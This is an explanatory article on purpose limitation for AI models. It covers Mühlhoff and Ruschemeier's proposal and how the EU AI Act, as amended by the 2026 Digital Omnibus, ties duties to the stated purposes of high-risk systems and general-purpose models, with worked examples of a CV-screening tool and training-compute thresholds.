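Registration depends on what somebody could do with the model, whatever the developer intends. This works well for the hospital's model, which looks harmless if judged only by its stated purpose. But almost any competent language model can rank job applications, and so can a fairly crude text classifier. The proposal seems aimed mainly at very large or especially risky models, yet the criterion as written would also cover thousands of small ones, and an authority would have trouble reading all the entries.

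A developer that wants to publish the weights of a registered model must wait for the authority's decision. The authority can allow publication or require "hosted access", which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The hospital could then give access only to clinics and researchers, and independent experts could still examine the model. A developer that publishes the weights must publish its risk assessment with them.

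The authors say their rule would not stop anyone from publishing models freely, because it governs only how people use them afterwards. A model's stated purpose would bind anyone who downloads, changes or republishes it. But the same article defines "open-source" as releasing a model for anyone to reuse for any purpose. A model tied to a purpose is not open-source by that definition, however easy it is to download. The scheme may well be worth this restriction, but it does change what open release means.

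The scheme combines disclosure, a binding limit and prior permission, which it requires only for open release. If the hospital sold its model privately to the insurer, the sale would be illegal, but no approval step would block it beforehand, so the authority would have to notice it.

The scheme would not always require developers to fix a model's purpose before training. It calls for the purpose to be stated in advance, but leaves open whether it should be fixed at training or when the model reaches the market. For research projects, the purpose would be registered and limited after training. The Oxford Internet Institute, announcing a talk by the scheme's two authors in June 2025, describes the next stage of their work as linking the scheme to the AI Act's database and developing criteria for when to register, monitor or restrict a model's purposes.

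### The case for binding the model

The patients in the example gave voice recordings to improve treatment for others. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think they could reasonably object to an insurer profiting from the result, even if nobody could ever identify them. If hospitals allow this, fewer people may volunteer. The objection is even stronger when people never volunteered, as with the records that German law requires public health insurers to supply for research.

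This supports a narrower rule that could stand without the rest of the scheme, so someone who dislikes registers and lists of purposes could still accept it. Under the proposal, models and anonymised datasets produced under the GDPR's research privilege would have to stay within research.

Trust explains less about models built from bought or scraped data, because nobody made a promise to the people whose data was used. A hospital could also make the promise itself, in the consent form and in any contract for the model. The authors are not quite consistent about whose expectations count. In one article they want patients' reasonable expectations to extend to models that no longer contain their data. In the German article they reply to Isabel Hahn, who would judge purpose limitation by whether a use breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared their information. They say her argument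 cannot apply to an anonymous model because it has no data subject. But if patients' expectations still count when a model no longer contains their data, Hahn's argument can apply to that model too.

The paper puts more weight on the power a model gives its holder over strangers. It argues that the law should control this power before anyone uses it, much as environmental law restricts large operators before they cause damage.

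Suppose, though, that the insurer gets nothing from the hospital. It records its own callers, tells them it is collecting the recordings to assess risk, and trains a depression detector using its own claims records. The data and the model now have the same purpose, so the insurer complies with both rules, but it still has the power over applicants that the authors fear. Only their further requirement that the purpose be legitimate could stop it. The argument from power therefore supports public control over what models are for, but gives much less support to tying a model to the purpose of its data. That restriction could even favour large companies that collect their own data for broad purposes over small ones that depend on other people's models.

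The last argument is about privacy. Mühlhoff says the insurer violates the caller's "predictive privacy", because it learns something intimate about the caller without anyone leaking or stealing it. In the German article, a social media platform trains a model on 1,000 users to estimate how much people drink, so it can show some of them information about addiction. The model can then estimate how much user 1,001 drinks, though that user had no say in whether the first 1,000 shared their data.

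Consent cannot solve this, but the intrusion happens when somebody runs the model, and it would be just as intrusive if the hospital ran it on a patient who rang about back pain. A rule on inferences might fit the problem better. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, suggested applying purpose limitation to the "new data" that a system infers, so that the law would restrict how organisations use inferences rather than how many they draw. That would also cover a detector that the insurer built itself. But it would not help a caller who can't find out that the insurer made an inference, and that is the best reason to intervene earlier, at the sale.

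This has little bearing on generative models. The German article lists fake news and fake images as another kind of misuse, but that harm comes from what users produce and has little to do with why someone collected the training data.

### Individual control and collective harm

Both the GDPR's purpose limitation and the proposed one make somebody answerable for later uses and give an authority a standard for checking them. The proposal would extend the authority's supervision to anonymous data and models.

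The two rules differ most in whom they protect. The GDPR's rule gives individuals control, so a person can waive it by consenting to a new purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to protect strangers, groups and public trust in institutions. In their view, a patient could not release the depression model to the insurer, because that would give away other people's privacy. In *AI models*, an interview with both of them on the German technology news site heise online, Ruschemeier says that "no individual can make such a big decision". This is a coherent reason to take the decision away from individuals, but someone else then has to make it.

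### Who decides which purposes are good?

The authors want a democratically legitimate institution to decide which purposes to permit, with various interest groups taking part, and they would eventually like a list of these purposes. They would model this on the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on access to health records that was still a proposal when they wrote and that the EU has since adopted. It names purposes for which others may reuse health data, such as public health monitoring, statistics, teaching and the development of medical products. It also forbids some, including advertising and decisions that exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums. The authors say their proposal is not radical, given this precedent.

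The change would be bigger than that suggests. The Health Data Space governs one kind of sensitive record, which researchers obtain through an official channel. With a similar list for AI models, a public body would decide what people may use a general technology for. Ruschemeier acknowledges the difficulty in the interview, saying that the state has to justify a ban in a liberal society and that she sees "no constitutional basis for regulating anonymized data". That is awkward for the dataset rule, which regulates such data. She thinks models are easier to regulate because building them takes infrastructure. This is true of the largest models, but a depression detector is probably small enough to train on ordinary equipment.

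The two authors justify the burden on grounds of proportionality, the principle that a restriction must be in balance with what it achieves. The more people a model could affect, and the more important the interests at stake, the more regulation is warranted. Few people would dispute that. But the German article also assumes that AI's benefits to society are still speculative in most fields while its harms are proven. Ruschemeier says in the interview that AI is already improving some medical treatment, for instance in imaging. The assumption is hard to defend by 2026, and the case for restricting the sale to the insurer doesn't depend on it.

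The Health Data Space's ban on insurance decisions applies whatever purpose the hospital recorded before training, so it is a better precedent for prohibiting certain uses than for requiring every developer to declare intended uses.

### How broad is "medical care"?

The authors give "medical care" as an example of a purpose that a developer might state. That purpose would clearly rule out using a model to set insurance premiums. But an insurer might run the depression model on its members' calls to offer them therapy, which looks like medical care, and would then have a record of who is depressed. A company doctor could similarly claim to be using the model for medical care.

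A narrower purpose, such as "diagnosing depression in adult psychiatric patients", would close these routes, but it would also stop a colleague from testing whether the model can detect early signs of Parkinson's disease. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that people can describe purposes at different levels of abstraction, and say this makes it important to settle who defines them. A list of forbidden uses would also help, because the hospital could then state a fairly broad purpose without letting the insurer use the model to set premiums.

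### What happens to useful reuse

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argued in 2013 that if big data is interesting because it reveals patterns nobody foresaw, then limiting its purpose in advance is presumptuous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that this point supports their proposal. Their rule applies mainly to the finished model, so researchers could explore data freely under a purpose such as "basic research", and a new review would be needed only when somebody wanted to use a resulting model in practice.

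This answer works reasonably well for the hospital if the review is quick. But the proposal doesn't specify how long an authority may take, or how it should weigh benefits it cannot yet see. A crisis helpline might save lives with the depression model, but under the strictest reading of the rule it would have to wait for a decision or train its own. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the dataset rule. If training must follow the purpose for which the data was collected, researchers exploring a supermarket's records would already be in breach, unless a research privilege covered them.

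Snyder Caron and Gupta accepted some loss of this kind. They called naming a system's purposes at the design stage and keeping to them "a very good exercise", and thought the benefit of reassuring the public far outweighed a "hypothetical loss to society", which they did not estimate. They also wanted consent from the people in the data for each new purpose, though Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reject consent as a safeguard. They conceded that stating a purpose is not enough when it is impractical to confine a business application or research project to it.

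### Models trained on the whole web

All of this assumes that somebody collected the training data for a particular purpose. On the web, people post on forums to argue about football or ask about a rash, and a developer later copies everything. The "purposes for which the data was collected" might be the developer's own purpose in copying the pages, which was to train a language model. The model rule would then forbid almost nothing, because the model and its data would always have the same purpose. Or they might be the purposes for which people wrote the pages, but then hardly anything on the web would qualify, and no developer could prove the purposes behind trillions of words.

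The paper does not settle on one of these readings. The German article is more direct. It would rule out open-purpose models among those the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, a class that covers the most capable general-purpose models. Models in this class would instead be limited to a democratically agreed list of permitted purposes, actors and contexts. This is the most far-reaching part of the proposal, since it would end today's leading chatbots in their present form. Ruschemeier also says in the interview that large technology companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, and adds that she is "not particularly hopeful".

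One possible defence of purpose limitation is that most people don't need an open-purpose model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Canadian members of parliament that most applications in business, science and medicine call for a system specialised in one kind of question, according to openparliament.ca. He was arguing for closer oversight of general systems, which he expected to push developers towards specialised ones. But he also pointed out that developers can make a specialised system out of a general one. In 2020, Snyder Caron and Gupta recommended fine-tuning a general language model such as GPT-2 for a narrow task as a way to use less personal data. A law that forbade training general models would also rule out the specialised models built on them, unless it permitted training a model to serve as a base for others.

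Holman's *Foreword and summary* introduces a response by a group of British practitioners to a 2024 consultation on generative AI and purpose limitation. The group saw no good reason why generative AI should fail to comply with the principle, but if it did, they wanted the principle "reframed" to fit the technology. They were discussing the existing rule for personal data, which the CNIL has already loosened for general models.

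## What must a developer declare under the EU AI Act when a system has a set purpose?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would tie a trained model to a purpose. The EU AI Act already attaches many duties to a stated purpose, but the purpose is that of an AI system, the finished product that somebody sells or uses. A program that ranks job applicants is a system, and the weights inside it are a model. The provider must state the purpose by the time the product reaches the market, which may be long after training.

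Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. According to the marked-up text of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority finds this purpose in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Unstated intentions don't count, and a salesperson can widen the purpose by accident. If the manual limits a program to sorting customer complaints but the brochure shows a recruiter using it to sort job candidates, the brochure also counts toward the intended purpose.

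### Which purposes bring in the strict rules

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Nearly every entry in Annex III begins with the words "AI systems intended to be used".

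The same software can be high-risk or not depending on what the provider offers it for. A text classifier falls under the strict rules if the provider sells it for filtering job applications, but not if the provider sells it for sorting complaints about lost parcels. The Act has no general duty to declare a purpose, so a provider selling the classifier only for parcel complaints does not have to file a declaration.

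### What the provider has to put in writing

The provider of a high-risk system must base most of its compliance work on the system's intended purpose. Article 9 requires it to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must also test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit this purpose. Article 10 requires the training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, and to reflect the places and groups of people the system is intended for.

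Under Annex IV, the technical documentation starts with the system's intended purpose. It also describes the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is "designed to optimise for", and where the training data came from, and it includes signed and dated test reports. The instructions for use must state the purpose, and the deployer must take measures to follow them. The provider also enters a description of the purpose in an EU database. For police and migration systems, the entry goes into a non-public section.

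The Act also requires providers to consider uses they did not intend. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a recruiter told to treat a ranking as a guide might instead reject everyone below tenth place without reading their applications. The provider must evaluate the risks of such misuse, warn deployers about it in the instructions, and design human oversight with it in mind.

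Article 6 does not mention foreseeable misuse, so a complaint sorter does not become high-risk merely because its provider predicts that customers will use it on job applicants. However, the European Commission wants to interpret the purpose of broadly marketed systems more generously. Article 9 is oddly drafted, because one paragraph links the provider's countermeasures to the risks of intended use, while a later one covers risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole procedure. The broader reading makes more sense, since there would be little point in evaluating misuse and then ignoring it.

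### Does any of this apply before training?

Formally, the EU AI Act does not require developers to declare a purpose before training. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, so no authority can use the Act to demand a statement of purpose from a company that is still training. A separate exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It would cover a hospital that ran a depression model for research, but not an insurer that used the model to set premiums.

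The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial on actual job applicants. A provider that runs such a trial of a system listed in Annex III has to register the trial and describe the system's intended purpose. This can be the earliest declaration the Act requires, but the system has already been trained by then.

The documents nevertheless cover decisions made during development. A provider can't honestly report that it set its test thresholds in advance if it chose them after seeing the results, or justify its design choices by a purpose it thought of a year later. It would have to admit that the purpose played no part in those choices and show that the finished system suits it anyway. Choosing late can also be expensive. If an outside body assesses the system, as can happen with biometric systems, and finds the training data unsuitable, the provider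 has to retrain the system before reapplying.

This pressure fixes the purpose of the system early, but not necessarily the purpose of the model. Annex IV allows providers to use pre-trained systems or tools from others, and for these it requires only a description of how the provider used or changed them. A company can take a language model trained for no particular use, decide to screen CVs with it, and write truthful documentation from that day on. The Act comes fairly close to requiring a purpose before training for a small model trained from scratch, but for anything built on a large existing model, it requires one only after most of the training is over.

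### The original purpose of the data

Article 10(2)(b) is the part of the Act closest to purpose limitation. It requires the provider's data governance to cover how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection". A provider that buys old job applications therefore has to find out why they were originally collected.

The AI Act doesn't require a provider to do anything with the original purpose of its data after stating it. Suppose a provider writes that employers collected job applications to fill vacancies between 2015 and 2022, and that it now uses them to train a commercial ranking program. That entry is complete whether or not the two purposes are compatible. Unlike the Act, a compatibility rule would make the provider compare them and stop if they conflicted. Annex IV requires the provider to document where the data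 came from, but doesn't mention its original purpose.

The GDPR, which the AI Act does not change, still governs the comparison. But the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must state that the system complies with the GDPR. A provider that knows its data was collected for an incompatible purpose would be signing a doubtful statement. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights, plausibly including data protection authorities, can also ask for the documentation, so a written record of the original purpose could help them build a case.

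The Act doesn't require providers to record the purpose for which anonymised data was originally collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's dataset rule would require proof of that purpose, and would forbid training if the new purpose did not fit it.

### What happens when the purpose changes

A provider that changes the purpose of its own high-risk system after release may have to repeat the conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the purpose the system was assessed for, and Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

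Article 25 deals with everyone else. A distributor, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that buys the complaint sorter and sets it to filter applicants therefore becomes the provider of a recruitment system, and is responsible for its risk management, documentation and registration. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate by supplying documentation, technical access and information about known limitations. This duty doesn't apply if the original company has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus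 on AI, a July 2026 amending regulation, spelled out the cooperation duties and added fines for breaching them, so providers have a good reason to include that restriction in every manual.

Repurposing is thus legal for anyone who meets the Act's obligations. If the insurer built the hospital's depression model into software for pricing health insurance, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III lists that use. The hospital's original purpose for the model would not matter. As supplier, the hospital would even have to agree in writing to give the insurer the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless the hospital had published the model under a free and open-source licence. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the original purpose to block the sale, whereas Article 25 assigns responsibility afterwards.

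A deployer may not become a provider if it uses a recruitment system, without any technical change, to choose which staff to promote. The third trigger doesn't apply, because the system was already high-risk and has only moved to another high-risk use. It is arguable whether a new use alone is a "modification". The deployer is probably still in breach of its duty to follow the instructions.

### Can a provider choose a convenient purpose?

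For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. It also decides whether its system is high-risk. A provider can save a great deal of money by describing its product modestly.

The provider can leave the sensitive use out of its description. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them, and any limits must be clear and consistent across all materials. But a provider can keep recruitment out of all its materials and still sell its sorter to recruitment agencies, although an authority might then ask why so many of its customers are in recruitment.

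The provider can instead admit the sensitive use and claim the exemption in Article 6(3). A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions, and meets at least one of four conditions. The provider must intend the system to perform a narrow procedural task, to improve the result of work a person has already completed, to detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or to prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work.

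A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release and show it to authorities on request. It must also register the system, its purpose and the condition it relies on. The original Act also required a short summary of the grounds, but the Digital Omnibus on AI deleted that requirement (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Recital 22 of the amending law describes the change as simplification and states that registration remains crucial for public accountability. But the deletion makes the public entry much less useful, because outsiders can see that a company claims its tool is "preparatory" but not why.

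Nobody knows yet how often providers will declare a convenient purpose to escape these duties, because the classification rules don't apply yet. Authorities can deter this by overruling the classification and, under Article 80, fining a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Under Article 25, a convenient purpose often moves the duties to the customer instead of removing them. That protects job applicants only if the customer knows it has become a provider, and a shop with twelve employees probably won't know this.

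EU legislators have since written one rule that does not rely on the stated purpose. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on selling them covers systems intended for this. It also covers systems whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider can't avoid the ban just by calling its product a photo editor. The drafters apparently thought a declared purpose was too easy to manipulate here, and the same worry applies, less dramatically, to recruitment software.

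### The postponed deadlines

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a separate law from the proposed Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now |
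|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and registration, but these have little effect until a system can be classed as high-risk.

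Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Because the wording refers to changes in design, a provider could argue that giving unchanged software a new stated purpose is not a design change.

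### A CV-screening tool from design to market

Suppose a software company wants to build a tool that ranks applications for office jobs in France and Germany. Annex III covers tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's draft guidelines include screening CVs. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, so leaving the final choice to a recruiter doesn't necessarily avoid that classification. Ranking candidates by their predicted suitability is also profiling, which rules out an exemption from high-risk status. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout could probably claim the exemption.

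The company's timetable might look like this:

| Date | Step | What the company must declare |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | It settles on the idea and the countries. | Nothing |
| April 2027 | It buys 200,000 old applications from employers. | Under the GDPR, a specified purpose for the training. It also needs a lawful route for the reuse, such as the compatibility test. Under the AI Act, nothing yet, but it needs to find out why the employers collected the data. |
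| September 2027 | It trains the model and tests it in-house. | Nothing under the AI Act. It should write down its design reasons and test thresholds now, because it will need them later. |
| January 2028 | It tries the tool on real applicants at one employer. | A registration of the trial that describes the intended purpose |
| May 2028 | It completes its own conformity assessment. | The purpose, in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. It also signs the declaration of conformity, which names the system but need not state its purpose. |
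| Early June 2028 | It registers the tool. | The purpose, in the EU database |
| Late June 2028 | It makes its first sale. | Nothing new. It must keep the documentation for ten years, until June 2038. |
| March 2029 | It adds a function that scores existing staff for promotion. | The new purpose, in updated documents and a new conformity assessment, unless it planned the function in the first one |

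The AI Act first requires a declaration in January 2028, four months after training. Without the trial, the company would not have to file anything until June. Only the GDPR requires a statement before training.

The company could also have hurried to sell the finished tool to a private employer in November 2027. It could then have kept selling the same version after the deadline without a conformity assessment, registration or instructions stating the purpose. The promotion function of March 2029 would probably have been the first change to bring the tool under the high-risk rules.

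## How does the EU AI Act treat models that have no single purpose?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a provider intends an AI system to do. A large language model can draft letters, write code and rank job applicants, and its provider may intend all of these uses or none in particular. The Act covers such models separately in Chapter V, where a provider's duties depend mainly on how much computation it used for training. The provider must also state the tasks it intends the model to perform, but it can wait until release, and Chapter V does not stop anyone from using the model for other tasks.

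### How a law about purposes came to cover general models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. A company that sold a text generator without intending it for recruitment, credit scoring or any other use listed as high-risk would have had no high-risk duties. If a customer then turned it into a recruitment tool, all of those duties would have fallen on the customer, including duties about training data it had never seen. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, proposed writing this exemption into the text, so that selling a general-purpose system would not in itself bring it under the Act.

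Over the following year the governments changed course. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. The Commission would later adapt the requirements for these systems. But Article 4c let a provider avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

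Article 4c amounted to a declaration of excluded uses, and its good-faith condition would have been hard to apply. Under a strict reading, hardly any provider could have relied on the exclusion, because the provider of any competent chatbot has reason to think that some employer will use it to screen CVs. Under a lenient reading, a sentence in the manual ruling out such uses would have been enough.

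Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its Article 28b covered "foundation models", models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Before release, the provider would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check its data sources, and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied whatever purpose the provider stated, and a disclaimer would not have removed them.

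Companies and some governments opposed placing such duties on the models. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME published in June 2023, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. In a joint paper of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued more broadly that the risks lie in the applications rather than the technology, and that developers of foundation models should bind themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but the argument has merit. Only the customer knows whether it is using the model to sort parcel complaints or job applications, so only the customer can test whether its product does that job fairly.

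In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, organised a reply in the form of an open letter from more than fifty experts and organisations. The signatories argued that many risks arise while the developer is building the model, especially from the training data, and that companies further down the chain can neither see nor correct them. They also warned against letting developers shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which is roughly what Article 4c offered. This is a strong argument for making developers document their models and test them for general dangers, but a weaker one for giving them every high-risk duty, because a developer cannot measure accuracy on a task that nobody has named.

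Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the finished Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Council's earlier definition covered systems that the provider *intended* to perform generally applicable functions. Article 3(63) of the final Act instead covers a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. A developer therefore cannot avoid the general-purpose category by describing a narrow purpose.

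### Which models count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this definition into a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion weights. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality, but chose it because a precise list of qualifying abilities was not feasible and providers can estimate computation fairly easily.

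A model's actual abilities override the rule of thumb. The Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations. It generates text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it isn't a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe competently. The Commission says the same of models that only play chess, forecast weather or sharpen images. A smaller model does count if it turns out to be unusually versatile. So a developer whose model really can only transcribe has no duties under Chapter V, but labelling a conversational model "for transcription only" doesn't remove those duties.

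### What the provider has to write down

Article 53, which has applied to newly released models since August 2025, gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, and for national authorities, which can ask to see it;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their products;
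- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain, starting with "the tasks that the model is intended to perform" and the kinds of AI systems that can incorporate the model. The documentation must also include any acceptable use policy, the provider's own rules on what customers may not do, but the annex does not require a provider to have one or prescribe what it should forbid. The provider must also explain its main design choices, where the training data came from, how it selected the data and how much computation it used. Annex XII also includes the intended tasks in the information for companies that build on the model.

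A developer could meet the first item with the sentence that the CNIL accepts for language models under data protection law, which lists tasks such as question answering, translation and summarising. The CNIL wants that sentence before training, whereas the European Commission expects documentation for each model that a provider places on the market, and expects the provider to keep it up to date. A provider that later sees its model as a coding tool rather than a writing tool only has to edit the document, while the provider of a high-risk system might need a new assessment.

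The Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a form for providers. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. The form has an entry for "intended uses", with a recommended length of about 200 words. There, a provider can describe either the uses it intends, such as translation, programming assistance or customer support, or the uses it restricts or prohibits. A provider can therefore complete the entry without naming any intended use. This is a loose reading of Annex XI, which asks for intended tasks, but it may suit a general model better, because a provider can more easily keep a promise not to sell for a certain use than list everything its customers will do.

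Providers must disclose a general-purpose model's intended tasks to authorities on request and to companies building on the model, but the only document they must publish is a summary of the training content. Providers of high-risk systems must record why the personal data in their training sets was originally collected. Article 53 and Annex XI do not require this for general-purpose models, which use far more data, so only the GDPR addresses the original purpose of collection for those models.

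### The exemption for open models

The two documentation duties do not apply if the provider publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Legislators reasoned that open models help research and that publishing the weights already gives much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide.

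The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly, so the licence must generally permit use for any purpose. A provider loses the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and objective. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access or, in most cases, if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access.

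This works against purpose limitation. A university that publishes a language model "for medical research only" has to document its intended tasks, while a company that lets anybody use a similar model for nearly anything does not. If Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule bound everyone who downloads a model to its stated purpose, the model would probably not qualify as open under this interpretation. A safety restriction, such as a ban on scoring insurance applicants, might still be allowed because it forbids a specific harmful use rather than limiting people to one approved use.

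### The notice that comes before training

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

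Article 52 requires such a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. Because developers allocate computing power before a large training run, the European Commission concludes that they should estimate the total before starting and notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵. A developer with a lower estimate should track its actual use and notify the Commission if it later expects to pass the threshold.

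The Commission's reading that some providers must notify it in advance seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which exempts development work from the Act until the model reaches the market. But the Act's phrase "will be met" would make little sense if no provider had to notify in advance, so the Commission is probably right. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

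A developer can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. It can also estimate it from the model's design, since training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and the difficulty of applying them to complex designs. It also discusses how hard it is to check a declared training run or discover an undeclared one.

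The notice must contain the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it. The developer doesn't have to say what the model is for. It has to say more only if it claims that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. In that case, the Commission expects information about the capabilities the developer has achieved or anticipates, including forecast scores on standard tests. This is the closest Chapter V comes to requiring a declaration of capabilities before training. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts behind it later change substantially, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

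Planned safeguards do not count as an argument at this stage, because the Commission considers that a model with such safeguards still poses the risk, which the provider then has to manage. By the same logic, a promise to sell a very capable model only for customer service would not take it out of the class.

### Three models with numbers

Suppose three companies each plan a language model. The calculation multiplies weights by tokens by six.

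| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 800 million | 7 billion | 400 billion |
| Training text | 2 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely class | Not general-purpose | General-purpose | General-purpose with systemic risk |
| Declared before training | Nothing | Nothing | The estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ and how the company reached it |
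| Declared at release | Nothing under Chapter V | Intended tasks, use policy and other documentation; a public training summary. If the model is open, only the summary. | The same as the medium model, open or not, plus test strategies and results |

The GDPR still requires all three companies to have a purpose for training if their text contains personal data. The small company must also state an intended purpose if it builds its model into a high-risk system such as a CV-screening tool.

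Suppose the large company completes its plan on 1 February 2027 and starts training on 1 March. It has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Training then takes 52 days, until about 22 April. On the Commission's reading, the notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If the deadline instead ran from when training actually crossed 10²⁵ operations, around 15 March, the notice would be due near the end of that month, with the run a little over half finished. The company needs the list of intended tasks only when it releases the model, perhaps in the autumn.

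The large company also has duties in between, because the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run and says that providers must assess systemic risk throughout it. The assessment covers what the model might do no matter who uses it. Under the Code of Practice it centres on dangerous capabilities, so the company's own intentions again matter little.

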